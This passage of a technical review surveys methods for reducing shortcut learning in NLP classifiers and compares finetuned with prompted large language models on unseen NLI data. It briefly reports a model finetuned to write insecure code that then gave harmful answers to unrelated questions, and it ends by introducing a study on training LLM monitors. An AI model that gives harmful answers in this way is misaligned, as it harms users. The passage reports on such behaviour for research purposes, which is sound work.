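The bias-only models that He and colleagues used show how hard it is to separate spurious cues from meaning. A BERT classifier that received only the hypothesis scored 61.8% on SNLI. Another model, which added up the word vectors in each sentence and ignored word order, scored 81.2%. As He and colleagues acknowledge, a classifier that accurate presumably uses some real evidence about meaning. The training method therefore discourages the main model from learning that evidence along with the spurious cues.

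### Gains where the researchers knew the shortcut

Both teams report improvements on challenge sets. He and colleagues found that BERT and two older models did better on two NLI challenge sets but slightly worse on ordinary test data, where the older models lost more accuracy. They expected some loss because the method is not designed to maximize accuracy in the source domain and reduces what the model learns from examples that fit the shortcut. Deleting every training example that the bias-only model classifies correctly, a cruder method, lowered ordinary accuracy much more.

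Clark and colleagues improved accuracy on all five of their out-of-domain tests, including HANS. The largest gain was 12 points, on questions about images. The gain was 9 points on a version of SQuAD with distracting sentences added to the passages, and 6 points on trivia questions about kinds of entities absent from the training questions.

Clark and colleagues designed each bias-only model with its test in mind. The one for HANS used shared words, and the one for the trivia questions used a program that recognises names of people, places and other entities. This is a fair way to find out whether a known shortcut causes a known failure, but someone facing an unseen domain doesn't know which shortcut will fail there. Clark and colleagues also chose a setting for one version of the method by its results on the test sets, which they describe as an important caveat.

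Clark and colleagues' experiments with artificial cues show that multiplying the main model's probabilities by those of a bias-only model can overcorrect. The method assumes that, once the label is known, the cue and the rest of the text are independent. To break that assumption, they added two tokens to each MNLI hypothesis. The token at the start usually indicated the correct label, and the one at the end showed whether the first was reliable or random. When the first token was random, the main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model's influence. As a result, the main model still used the first token, but as evidence against the label it indicated. When tested alone, it assigned that label an average probability of only 22.5%, compared with the roughly 33% expected if it had ignored the token.

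Their remedy is to let the main model decide how far to trust the bias-only model on each example:

p(y | x) ∝ p_main(y | x) × p_bias(y | x)^g(x)

When g(x) is 0, the bias-only model has no influence, and when g(x) is 1, the formula is unchanged. With this change, the average probability was 34.5%. Real text may need this correction too, because the rest of the text can contain evidence about when lexical overlap is unreliable. In about half of the MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks.

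### Little gain from SNLI to MNLI

MNLI is a broader test of classifiers trained on SNLI, because it was not designed to defeat a particular shortcut. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) compiles earlier results for these classifiers. The table shows how four debiasing methods changed their accuracy on MNLI's two development sets, which cover different genres.

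| Method | Classifier | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary that removes label cues from the hypothesis | LSTM | +1.38 | +1.67 |
| Several such adversaries | LSTM | +0.80 | −0.10 |
| Multiplying by a bias-only model | BERT | −0.79 | −0.49 |
| Focal loss with a bias-only model | BERT | −0.82 | +0.02 |

All four methods used settings chosen with the help of out-of-distribution data, which should have favoured them. Even so, the method that had improved accuracy on HANS slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiments, BERT's accuracy fell by 8.5 points from SNLI to MNLI, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

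One likely reason is that the shortcut still works in MNLI. The two datasets share most of their annotation procedure, and negation words are associated with contradiction in both. A classifier that stops using them loses a feature that would have helped on MNLI. The small losses therefore suggest that this shortcut did not cause SNLI classifiers' lower accuracy on MNLI, and they don't show that debiasing failed to remove it.

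### When nobody has named the shortcut

A bias-only model built by hand can address only the cues that its designers thought of. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama et al., 2020) removes this limitation by using an ordinary classifier trained on a small part of the data as the biased model. The method relies on simplicity bias. The classifier should learn the easiest cues first, so its confident predictions can reveal which training examples a shortcut solves. If a core feature is just as easy to learn, the method will also weaken the main model's training signal for that feature.

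Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for the shortcut in the weights. Their method, GRASP, starts with an ordinary round of finetuning that leaves the pretrained weights frozen and learns a small matrix of changes, ΔW, for each of many weight matrices. The main direction of each ΔW, written as two unit vectors u and v, is supposed to represent the spurious factor. They discard the changes and finetune again, removing the part of each gradient g that lies along this direction:

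g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

In one test, a model finetuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to 4.0% of unrelated questions, not counting incoherent replies. GRASP reduced that rate to zero, while the model's score on the coding task fell from 93.9 to 92.3.

GRASP assumes that one spurious factor runs through all the training examples and affects the weights more strongly than the task does. This assumption is plausible for code written to a single malicious brief, but NLI artifacts consist of many weak cues, each found in a small share of the examples. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested models that generate text, not classifiers in unseen domains, so their results show only that some spurious factors can be removed without labels for those factors.

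### Groups and hard examples

Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, change what training tries to minimise. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), divides the training data into groups and minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over classifiers f: max over groups k of (average loss of f on group k)

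Suppose 5% of comments belong to a small group, such as harmless comments that mention a religion, and the other 95% belong to a large group. Classifier A has a loss of 0.1 on the large group and 1.5 on the small one. Classifier B has losses of 0.3 and 0.5. Plain finetuning would select A because its average loss is 0.17, compared with 0.31 for B. Group DRO would select B because its loss on its worst group is 0.5, compared with 1.5 for A.

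Group DRO requires someone to label the groups, and each group must occur in the training data. It is therefore best suited to failures such as those in Civil Comments, where classifiers did badly on some groups of comments from a familiar source. If group DRO raises accuracy on harmless comments about religion, that is evidence that the classifier had relied on identity terms. The gain doesn't show whether the method would help with comments from another website, because none of the groups cover the new vocabulary there.

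*Just Train Twice* (Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids labelling groups. The method trains a classifier in the ordinary way, finds the training examples the classifier gets wrong, and trains a second classifier with more weight on those examples. If the first classifier relied on a shortcut, its mistakes should include many minority examples.

They will also include examples with wrong labels. Stacey and colleagues ran into this problem in a related experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a language model that outside users can finetune but whose training procedure they can't change. They started with 10,000 SNLI examples and replaced up to 500 for each label, keeping the total the same. In one version, the replacements were examples that the finetuned model had misclassified. In others, they were examples it was uncertain about, examples that GPT-4o-mini rated as difficult, or examples that GPT-4o-mini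 wrote.

The table shows average accuracy over five runs. The hard datasets are six NLI test sets, including ANLI, on which the ordinary finetuned model scored below 70%. The easier datasets are five others, including MNLI. The last column shows how often one of the researchers disagreed with the label in samples of 50 examples.

| Replacement examples | Hard datasets | Easier datasets | Disputed labels |
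|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 79.6% | 4% |
| Misclassified | 59.4% | 78.6% | 54% |
| Uncertain | 61.1% | 80.3% | 24% |
| Rated difficult | 60.5% | 79.9% | 16% |
| Written by the model, short and simple | 58.8% | 83.3% | 4% |
| Written by the model, long and complex | 60.9% | 82.2% | 12% |

A rough calculation explains why so many of the misclassified examples had disputed labels. The finetuned model disagreed with about 7.5% of SNLI's test labels, and the researcher disputed about 4% of the training labels. If the model also disagrees with most of the disputed labels, they will make up around half of its apparent errors. The 4% comes from only two examples out of 50, so the close match with the observed share is partly luck. But the problem is general, because the number of wrong labels is fixed, so they make up a larger share of the apparent errors when the first classifier is more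 accurate.

Choosing uncertain examples worked better, although the gain of 1.5 points on the hard datasets became statistically significant only when Stacey and colleagues increased the number of runs from five to twenty. Short synthetic examples from a variety of domains produced larger gains on the easier datasets, raising average accuracy by 3.7 points and accuracy on SciTail from 72.6% to 81.7%. These examples were no harder than SNLI's own, so training on harder examples can't explain the improvement.

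The gain from synthetic examples could come from fewer shortcuts, since examples written by GPT-4o-mini may lack some of the crowdworkers' habits, but it could equally come from more varied language and subjects. Stacey and colleagues also generated examples in the genres of MNLI's training data. Training on these raised accuracy on those genres to 87.8%, compared with 87.9% for synthetic examples from other domains. Familiarity with the target's subject matter therefore seems to have contributed little, but the experiment can't separate the effect of general variety from that of losing SNLI's cues.

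The benefits also depended on the model. Long, complex examples raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on the hard datasets from 65.9% to 68.7%, but lowered the accuracy of Command R, another commercial model, from 59.5% to 58.2%. Stacey and colleagues trained Command R on text written by GPT-4o-mini instead of its own, so the difference may come partly from the text.

### Changing the label with small edits

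The revised film reviews that Kaushik and colleagues collected can also serve as training data. Because the edits were small, an original and its revision usually name the same director. When a classifier is trained on both versions, the director's name appears equally often with each label, so it doesn't help predict the label.

But the edits can also hide core features. Suppose each review has two of them, a comment on the plot and a comment on the acting, and each predicts the right label 85% of the time. An editor flips the label by reversing the plot comment and leaves the acting comment alone. In the revised reviews, the acting comment then predicts the right label only 15% of the time. Over the originals and revisions together, it is right half the time, just like the director's name. A classifier trained on this data would learn to ignore both the acting comment and the director's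 name, and would do badly in a domain where people mostly discuss the acting.

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2022) found that crowdworkers' edits were not diverse enough, which they give as a reason for the method's limited benefits on unseen data. Training could teach a classifier to use the core features that people had edited but discourage it from using other core features. More pairs would not solve the problem if people kept editing the same kinds of words.

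### Cues whose strength varies

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires no list of shortcuts, but it does require training data divided into parts, called environments, between which the strength of the shortcuts varies. The practical version minimises

sum over environments e of [ R_e(f) + λ (dR_e(w · f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

where R_e(f) is the classifier's average loss in environment e, and w multiplies all its scores. The derivative is zero when making the classifier slightly more or less confident would not reduce its loss in that environment. The setting λ controls how heavily training penalises a failure to meet this condition.

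Suppose a cue is right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another of the same size. A classifier trained on both in the ordinary way assigns a probability of 80% to the label the cue indicates, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. The derivatives are +0.139 and −0.139, so both environments incur a penalty. A cue that was right 80% of the time in both would incur no penalty. IRM therefore favours the stable cue, even if the unstable one is more accurate on average.

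Grunenwald and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on shortcuts with different origins. In one set of experiments, the label determined which token they inserted before common words such as "the". In another, a hidden random variable influenced both the label and the token. In the third, they selected examples so that a feature already in the text tended to agree with the label. Each shortcut's association with the label was stronger in one training environment than in the other and was reversed in the test data. The table shows test accuracy after plain training and after IRM.

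| Source of the shortcut | Helpfulness of book reviews | Topic of news articles | Genre of films |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label determines the token | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| A hidden variable affects both | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection of examples | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine cases, and the gains tended to grow with the difference between the environments. It also helped on biographies in which gender was a cue to profession. When the test data reversed that association, IRM raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43.4% to 78.8%. Plain training was least accurate on similar professions, such as attorney and paralegal, where the text contains fewer other clues and gender is a more useful cue in training.

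IRM has given weaker results on ordinary domains. Grunenwald and colleagues point out that Koh and colleagues found no consistent advantage for IRM over plain training in *WILDS*. They also describe *IRM – When It Works and When It Doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021), which found limited benefits when the environments were MNLI's natural genres, but better results when the researchers built environments to differ in the strength of a known bias. MNLI used the same annotation procedure for every genre, so its artifacts may be about equally strong in all of them. If so, IRM cannot tell them from core features.

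In another experiment, they measured how much the classifier still relied on the shortcut and how much removing it reduced accuracy. They inserted actors' names into 5% of the IMDb training reviews, with Morgan Freeman usually in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. They then tested the classifier on each test review unchanged, with the name that matched its sentiment, and with the other name.

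| Test review | Plain training | IRM with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Name fits the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| No name inserted | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name contradicts the sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM reduced the spread between the three conditions from 29.6 points to 5.5, so the classifier relied on the names much less. But accuracy on unchanged reviews fell by 4.3 points, which suggests that the penalty also suppressed useful features. With λ = 10, pooled accuracy on the out-of-distribution test data was 74.5%, slightly higher than the 73.9% from plain training, but the classifier was more sensitive to the names than with λ = 100. Grunenwald and colleagues again trained only a linear layer on a frozen network.

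### Five methods on BOSS

Yuan and colleagues compared plain finetuning with five methods for improving robustness. EDA makes small random edits to the training texts. FreeLB alters the word vectors slightly, in directions that raise the loss. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the classifier already labels correctly with confidence, and label smoothing trains the classifier to be slightly less than certain. The fifth, an ensemble based on the work of Clark and colleagues, is the only one aimed directly at spurious features.

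The table shows average scores on the three unseen datasets for each task. Yuan and colleagues did not apply EDA or the ensemble to question answering.

| Method | Sentiment | Toxicity | NLI | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | 57.5 | 63.4 | 45.5 | 50.8 |
| EDA | 56.7 | 63.4 | 42.4 | – |
| FreeLB | 57.5 | 64.6 | 46.9 | 51.9 |
| Focal loss | 57.7 | 62.6 | 46.4 | 50.2 |
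| Label smoothing | 56.6 | 62.8 | 46.2 | 49.8 |
| Ensemble | 53.4 | 57.8 | 23.6 | – |

No method consistently beat plain finetuning. FreeLB was the most successful, but its largest average gain was 1.4 points, on NLI, where the plain classifier had lost 44 points. It raised accuracy more on AdvCivil alone, from 57.5% to 63.6%, perhaps because training on altered word vectors partly prepares a classifier for text with deliberate typos.

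EDA's largest gain is probably not a real improvement. Its score on ContractNLI rose from 37.1% to 46.3%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell from 89.4% to 65.6%. T0-3B and T5-3B, tested without finetuning, both scored 46.29% on ContractNLI, presumably because each gave every pair the same label. The classifier trained with EDA may have given nearly every pair the same label too. EDA's toxicity scores are also identical to those of plain finetuning on all four datasets, which looks like a copying error.

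The ensemble's results are poor evidence against debiasing. Its accuracy on Amazon reviews, the source domain, was 50.7%, compared with 90.9% for plain finetuning, so it had barely learned the task. It also scored the same 17.79% on ContractNLI and WANLI, about half what random guessing would achieve. Clark and colleagues and He and colleagues did not see accuracy fall this far. Yuan and colleagues don't describe the bias-only model they used, and it is not obvious what one for Amazon reviews should contain. A fair test would start with a shortcut that the sentiment classifier is known to use.

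The comparison is more useful as evidence about general-purpose methods. Four of the five methods do not require guessing the shortcut correctly, and none of these four recovered more than a small part of the lost accuracy. They may have left some shortcuts intact, but the remaining loss could equally come from unfamiliar language or from labels that mean something different in the target domain.

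### Why targeted gains may not carry over

The gains on HANS and on reversed cues support the claim that reliance on shortcuts causes errors, because changing how the classifier was trained made the errors less common. But natural domains seldom reverse a cue, and may not even weaken it much. In the earlier model with one spurious and one core cue, a classifier that uses only the core cue is 85% accurate, while one that follows the spurious cue is as accurate as that cue is in the target domain. Removing the spurious cue therefore helps only if it is right less than 85% of the time there. If it is right 90% of the time, removing it lowers accuracy by 5 points, even though the cue is still spurious in the causal sense.

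This can account for large gains on HANS alongside small losses from SNLI to MNLI, without assuming that debiasing failed in either case. It also means that explaining a classifier's drop in accuracy in a particular domain requires evidence both that it uses certain shortcuts and that those shortcuts work less well there.

Spurious features could still explain most of the drop, since researchers can remove only the ones they know about. Stacey and colleagues also cite evidence that debiasing against one shortcut can increase a model's reliance on others. But if every remaining loss counts as evidence of an undiscovered shortcut, no experiment could count against the explanation. To test it, researchers have to name a feature and a domain where that feature should no longer predict the label.

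Some causes of the drop would remain even if a method removed every spurious feature. For example, making a classifier trained on book reviews ignore authors' names will not teach it that "reliable" is praise for a radio. Aspect-based sentiment would be a good task for measuring how much each cause contributes, because classifiers lose more than 20 points there on average and the vocabulary differs greatly between laptop and restaurant reviews. Researchers could remove one specific cue, confirm with edited reviews that the classifier no longer responds to it, and measure the target drop again over several runs. The reduction in the drop would estimate how much that cue contributes.

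## Does finetuning make a large language model worse on unseen data?

A large language model can classify text without finetuning, given a description of the task and perhaps a few labelled examples in its prompt. Finetuning might therefore raise its accuracy in the source domain and lower it in other domains. BERT had no earlier ability for finetuning to damage, because it could not label reviews or NLI pairs until it was finetuned.

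### Two ways to be worse

"Worse on unseen data" can mean two things. A finetuned model's accuracy on unseen data may be lower than its accuracy in the source domain (the source drop), or lower than the same model's accuracy on that data when it is prompted instead of finetuned.

A model's source drop can grow even when its accuracy on unseen data improves. Suppose a prompted model scores 85% on appliance reviews and 75% on tweets, and after finetuning on reviews it scores 95% and 80%. The source drop, which is the gap between the two scores, has grown from 10 points to 15, but the model is now better at classifying tweets. Only a comparison of tweet accuracy before and after finetuning can show whether finetuning made the model worse on tweets.

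### How finetuning could distort what a model has learned

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way this harm could arise. It compares full finetuning, which changes all the weights, with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only the classifier head.

The classification head starts with random weights, which is where the problem begins. Its first predictions are wrong, so the loss is high and training makes large changes to both the head and the pretrained layers beneath it, even though those layers may have needed no correction. These changes depend on the training text, so they alter the features of familiar text more than those of unfamiliar text. By the end of training, the head fits the altered features better than it fits the features of unfamiliar text.

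A model with three weights shows how this works. Suppose it represents a review by one number,

h = b₁ × (count of "well-written") + b₂ × (count of "reliable"),

and the head multiplies h by v to get a sentiment score. Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, so the two words count equally as praise. The correct score for a review with either word is 1, which makes v = 1 the ideal head. The training data are book reviews that each contain "well-written" once and never contain "reliable". With squared error, each small training step changes the weights in proportion to these amounts:

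- v changes by (1 − vb₁) × b₁
- b₁ changes by (1 − vb₁) × v
- b₂ does not change, because "reliable" never appears

Training stops when vb₁ = 1, but many pairs of v and b₁ satisfy that. If the steps are very small, b₁² − v² stays constant, so the starting value of the head determines which pair training reaches.

| Starting head | Final v | Final b₁ | Score for "well-written" | Score for "reliable" |
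|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three models fit the book reviews perfectly, but only the last one also gives "reliable" the correct score. This suggests training the head alone before finetuning the whole network. In the example, linear probing finds v = 1, so full finetuning has no error left to correct.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. The result requires good pretrained features and target data that vary in ways the training data do not. Finetuning can improve poor pretrained features, but linear probing cannot.

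They then tested the three methods on ten distribution shifts and found these average accuracies.

| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full finetuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing did better than full finetuning on eight of the ten OOD test sets. The two exceptions closely replicate the training data, so they involve little shift. Stopping training early did not remove the difference. Even when Kumar and colleagues used OOD accuracy to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full finetuning averaged 61.3% and linear probing 67.1%.

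### Does this happen with text?

All ten shifts involve images, so they are only indirect evidence about text. The measurements also suggest that deep networks differ from the three-weight model, in which finetuning does not move the unfamiliar word's feature at all. On a dataset of animal photographs, finetuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167.

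Some results on text fit the theory. Calderon and colleagues found that freezing the vectors for individual tokens reduced RoBERTa's worst target drop in sentiment classification. Mosbach and colleagues, in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared finetuning with a random head to pattern-based finetuning, which uses the model's own word predictions and so starts with a pretrained head. After training on 16 examples, the pattern-based models did better overall. But 16 examples may be too few to train a new head, whether or not finetuning distorts the features below it.

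Another of their experiments gives the theory less support. They combined pattern-based finetuning with LoRA, a method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices instead. If finetuning harms a model by changing it too much, we might expect LoRA to help, but it gave very similar results to training all the weights.

The random head also can't explain every loss of accuracy in large language models, because these models usually give the label as a word and need no new head. Finetuning could still change their features unevenly, but the large corrections at the start of training would have to come from something else, such as a difference between the model's usual answers and the dataset's labelling conventions.

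### GPT-4o-mini and Gemini before and after finetuning

Stacey and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that finetuning can harm large language models. They tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, first with prompts and then after finetuning on 10,000 SNLI examples. The table gives average accuracy on SNLI and on the hard and easier sets of unseen NLI data. They used the same sets to compare ways of choosing training examples.

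| Model | SNLI | Hard datasets | Easier datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 85.02% | 64.75% | 83.03% |
| GPT-4o-mini, finetuned | 92.47% | 59.62% | 79.63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | 82.39% | 76.85% | 79.15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, finetuned | 92.61% | 65.90% | 81.38% |

Finetuned GPT-4o-mini scores 32.9 points lower on the hard datasets than on SNLI, but the prompted model already scored 20.3 points lower. Finetuning widened the gap by 12.6 points, raising accuracy on SNLI by 7.5 points and lowering it on the hard datasets by 5.1. For Gemini, the gap grew from 5.5 points to 26.7, and about half of the increase came from lower accuracy on the hard datasets.

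The averages conceal large differences between datasets.

| Dataset | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, first development set | 84.6% → 86.9% | 83.2% → 88.3% |
| SciTail | 84.6% → 72.6% | 72.6% → 73.4% |
| ANLI, first round | 77.0% → 66.0% | 79.7% → 72.7% |
| COPA-NLI | 63.6% → 56.2% | 92.3% → 75.8% |
| INLI, implied entailments | 60.8% → 61.4% | 85.1% → 58.8% |
| INLI, other pairs | 87.3% → 80.2% | 84.6% → 85.1% |

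Both models improved on MNLI, whose crowdworkers followed nearly the same instructions as SNLI's. Gemini's gain on the easier datasets comes entirely from the two MNLI development sets, since its average change on the other three was zero.

About two thirds of Gemini's loss on the hard datasets comes from COPA-NLI and the implied entailments in INLI. In COPA-NLI, the model judges whether one event is a more likely cause or effect of the premise than another, such as whether someone packed an item in bubble wrap because it was fragile or because it was small. An implied entailment is a hypothesis that a reader would infer from the premise, although the premise doesn't state it. For example, in INLI, a premise in which neighbours whisper about a woman who drops litter on her overgrown lawn counts as entailing that they dislike how she neglects her property.

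SNLI's crowdworkers had to write entailed hypotheses that were definitely true. Finetuning on SNLI may therefore have taught Gemini a stricter standard for entailment, under which the neighbours' dislike is only likely. If so, part of its drop in accuracy is due to concept shift, and its ability to interpret the pairs may not have declined.

Two features of the experiment make it less certain that finetuning harmed GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. The prompted models saw three examples with written-out reasoning and could reason before answering, while the finetuned models gave only a label. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of finetuning with that of removing the reasoning, which may matter most on hard questions. Stacey and colleagues also ran the prompted GPT-4o-mini only once, whereas each finetuned score is an average of five runs.

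The 70% cut-off for hard datasets also uses finetuned GPT-4o-mini's own scores, so datasets where finetuning went badly tend to fall in the hard group, which exaggerates the model's drop in accuracy there. Averaging over all eleven unseen datasets avoids this problem, and finetuning still lowered accuracy by 4.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 5.0 for Gemini.

Some of the losses depend on the training data. When Stacey and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 MNLI examples instead of on SNLI, it scored 85.6% on SciTail, slightly above its prompted score. The SciTail loss after SNLI training therefore comes from something about SNLI, perhaps its narrow range of photo captions. On the hard datasets, however, MNLI training lowered average accuracy to 56.8%, further than SNLI training did.

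### Large language models and encoders

Even after these losses, the finetuned large language models did much better on the hard datasets than finetuned encoders. Encoders, such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, read a whole text at once instead of predicting the next word. Stacey and colleagues finetuned the encoders on SNLI's full training set of about 550,000 examples.

| Finetuned model | Training examples | SNLI | Hard datasets | Easier datasets |
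|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 550,000 | 92.6% | 42.6% | 76.9% |
| DeBERTa-large | 550,000 | 93.1% | 48.4% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Command R | 10,000 | 91.1% | 59.5% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10,000 | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

DeBERTa-large had the highest accuracy on SNLI but scored at least 11 points below each of the large language models on the hard datasets. On the easier datasets, it matched GPT-4o-mini. On COPA-NLI, which has two labels, the encoders scored about 51%, close to chance.

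Stacey and colleagues conclude that encoders are no longer a suitable baseline for research on robustness. That seems right for NLI, since a method that improves DeBERTa on ANLI may only achieve what a newer model already does. But the comparison does not show why the newer models do better. They are probably larger, and they have had much more pretraining. They also saw far fewer SNLI examples, which could have left them less specialised. Doubling GPT-4o-mini's training data from 10,000 examples to 20,000 hardly changed its accuracy on the hard datasets, so the number of examples is unlikely to explain much of the gap, though this pattern may not hold up to 550,000 examples.

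### Finetuned models that did as well as prompted ones

Mosbach and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about finetuning. They objected that earlier studies had compared finetuned and prompted models of very different sizes, such as RoBERTa-large and GPT-3, which has about 500 times as many weights. Differences in the results could therefore be due to model size rather than the method.

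To remove this difference, they compared prompting and finetuning on the same seven OPT models, which ranged from 125 million to 30 billion weights. Each model was given 16 labelled examples from MNLI or RTE, either in its prompt or as finetuning data. They tested it on the part of HANS that targets lexical overlap, and repeated this with ten different sets of examples. The table shows the finetuned models' lead over the prompted ones on HANS, in points of accuracy.

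| Model size | Examples from MNLI | Examples from RTE |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | +1 | +2 |
| 2.7 billion | +1 | +3 |
| 6.7 billion | +9 | +12 |
| 13 billion | +8 | +11 |
| 30 billion | 0 | −2 |

The finetuned models did about as well or better at every size. Mosbach and colleagues also found no clear disadvantage for finetuning in Pythia, another family of models, with up to 12 billion weights.

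They conclude that finetuning is better even for the 30-billion model, but this depends on how they chose among the copies of the weights saved during training. For the figures in the table, they chose the copy with the best in-distribution accuracy, which is all that someone facing an unseen domain can do. When they chose by accuracy on HANS itself, finetuning looked better, and much smaller models also appeared to generalise well. Fifty HANS examples were enough to tell good copies from bad ones. A team that can label 50 tweets could do the same, although tweets would then no longer be an unseen domain.

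Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, used more training data. They finetuned Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 examples of a single task. For each task, they compared the finetuned model with the original on two unseen datasets, prompting the original with up to seven examples.

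| Task | Finetuned on | Unseen datasets | Finetuned model compared with prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews | SST-2, Yelp reviews | About equal at best |
| Paraphrase | PAWS | QQP, STS-B | Better |
| NLI | MNLI | RTE, pairs written by GPT-3 | Better |

The result was different when the model had to write text. After finetuning on summaries of news articles, for example, Llama-2 summarised other kinds of text worse than the prompted model did. Yang and colleagues suggest that classification transfers more easily because the possible answers stay the same, while summaries in a new domain can be very different from those in the training data. This would explain why studies of finetuning can disagree when they mix the two kinds of task, but not why Stacey and colleagues found losses in NLI.

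### Why the studies disagree

The amount of training data may explain part of the contrast between the OPT experiments and those on GPT-4o-mini. A model learns what the task is from sixteen examples, but probably little about the habits of one dataset's crowdworkers, while it can learn both from ten thousand. The amount of data doesn't explain the contrast with Llama-2, though, because the training set sizes overlap. GPT-4o-mini scored 59.7% on the hard datasets after 5,000 SNLI examples, about the same as after 10,000.

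The choice of test sets probably matters more. Yang and colleagues tested NLI classifiers on RTE and on pairs written by GPT-3, neither of which was designed to be difficult. Stacey and colleagues also report mixed results on the easier sets, with gains on MNLI and losses elsewhere. HANS is a challenge set, but it targets a single weakness, and a model that learns the task from a few examples may avoid that weakness and still be unable to answer ANLI's questions.

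The prompted models also differed in how well they could do the task. When the OPT models had MNLI examples in their prompts, most scored close to chance on HANS, and the largest did well in only four of ten runs, so there was little ability for finetuning to damage. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini were already good at NLI, so training on one narrow dataset could lower their accuracy as well as raise it.

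Some of the individual scores fit this explanation. Before finetuning, GPT-4o-mini was 12 points ahead of Gemini on SciTail and 24 points behind it on implied entailments. Afterwards, they were within three points of each other on both. Finetuning on SNLI seems to have made them label these pairs in similar ways, which erased the better model's lead. On COPA-NLI, however, Gemini stayed almost 20 points ahead.

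The remaining difference is the written-out reasoning. Yang and colleagues had Llama-2 choose directly between the label words both before and after finetuning, so neither version wrote out reasoning first. Prompting GPT-4o-mini for a bare label on the same eleven datasets would show how much of its loss came from the missing reasoning. Without that experiment, we can say that a finetuned classifier can do worse than a good prompt on hard NLI data, but not that changing the weights caused the whole loss.

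### Prompted models on BOSS and on natural shifts

The two large benchmarks from 2023 also include prompted models. On BOSS, Yuan and colleagues found that smaller finetuned models were clearly more accurate in the source domain when they had enough training data, while large models with examples in their prompts did better on the unseen datasets. For example, gpt-3.5-turbo outperformed finetuned T5 on DynaSent.

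Calderon and colleagues saw a similar pattern on natural shifts. Finetuned models did best in the source domain, but models given a few examples in their prompts often beat them in other domains. The prompted models also lost accuracy outside their source domain. A prompted model's source domain is the one its examples come from, so changing those examples can lower its accuracy even though its weights stay the same.

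These results can help someone choose between a small finetuned model and a large prompted one. They can't show that finetuning made any model worse, because the comparison is between different models. Mosbach and colleagues' objection also applies here.

A prompted model can also score high on an unseen dataset without distinguishing its classes. On AdvCivil, T0-3B scored above every finetuned model that Yuan and colleagues compared, probably because it labeled nearly every text toxic.

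### Has the model already seen the test?

Large language models are pretrained on web text that may include public test sets and their answers, so a dataset left out of finetuning may still have been in the pretraining data. Yuan and colleagues raise this possibility for gpt-3.5-turbo, and Stacey and colleagues raise it for the commercial models they tested, whose makers don't publish their training data in full.

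Test-data contamination of this kind can distort both comparisons. It can make a large model look more robust than an encoder that never saw the answers, and it can make finetuning look harmful. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test set and has memorised the answers to a quarter of the rest, so it scores 70% when prompted. If finetuning on other data makes it forget those answers, its score falls to 60% even though it can do the task as well as before.

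Finetuning lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on INLI's ordinary pairs from 87.3% to 80.2%. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain that loss. Stacey and colleagues used a version of the model from July 2024, and INLI came out in 2025, so its labelled pairs were probably not in the pretraining data. Memorised answers could, however, contribute to the loss on ANLI, which had been public since 2020.

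*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses formal languages, which are artificial sets of strings that follow exact rules. This is a stricter control because pretraining is unlikely to have supplied the answers. Finetuning did better than in-context learning on the language the examples came from, but the two did almost equally well on increasingly different languages. This agrees more with the OPT results than with those on GPT-4o-mini, though recognising artificial strings is very different from classifying English text.

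### When the instructions are part of the input

The NLI experiments all changed the text but kept the task the same. A large language model can also be given a new task in its prompt, and a finetuned model may fail to follow it. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion weights on both new text and new tasks.

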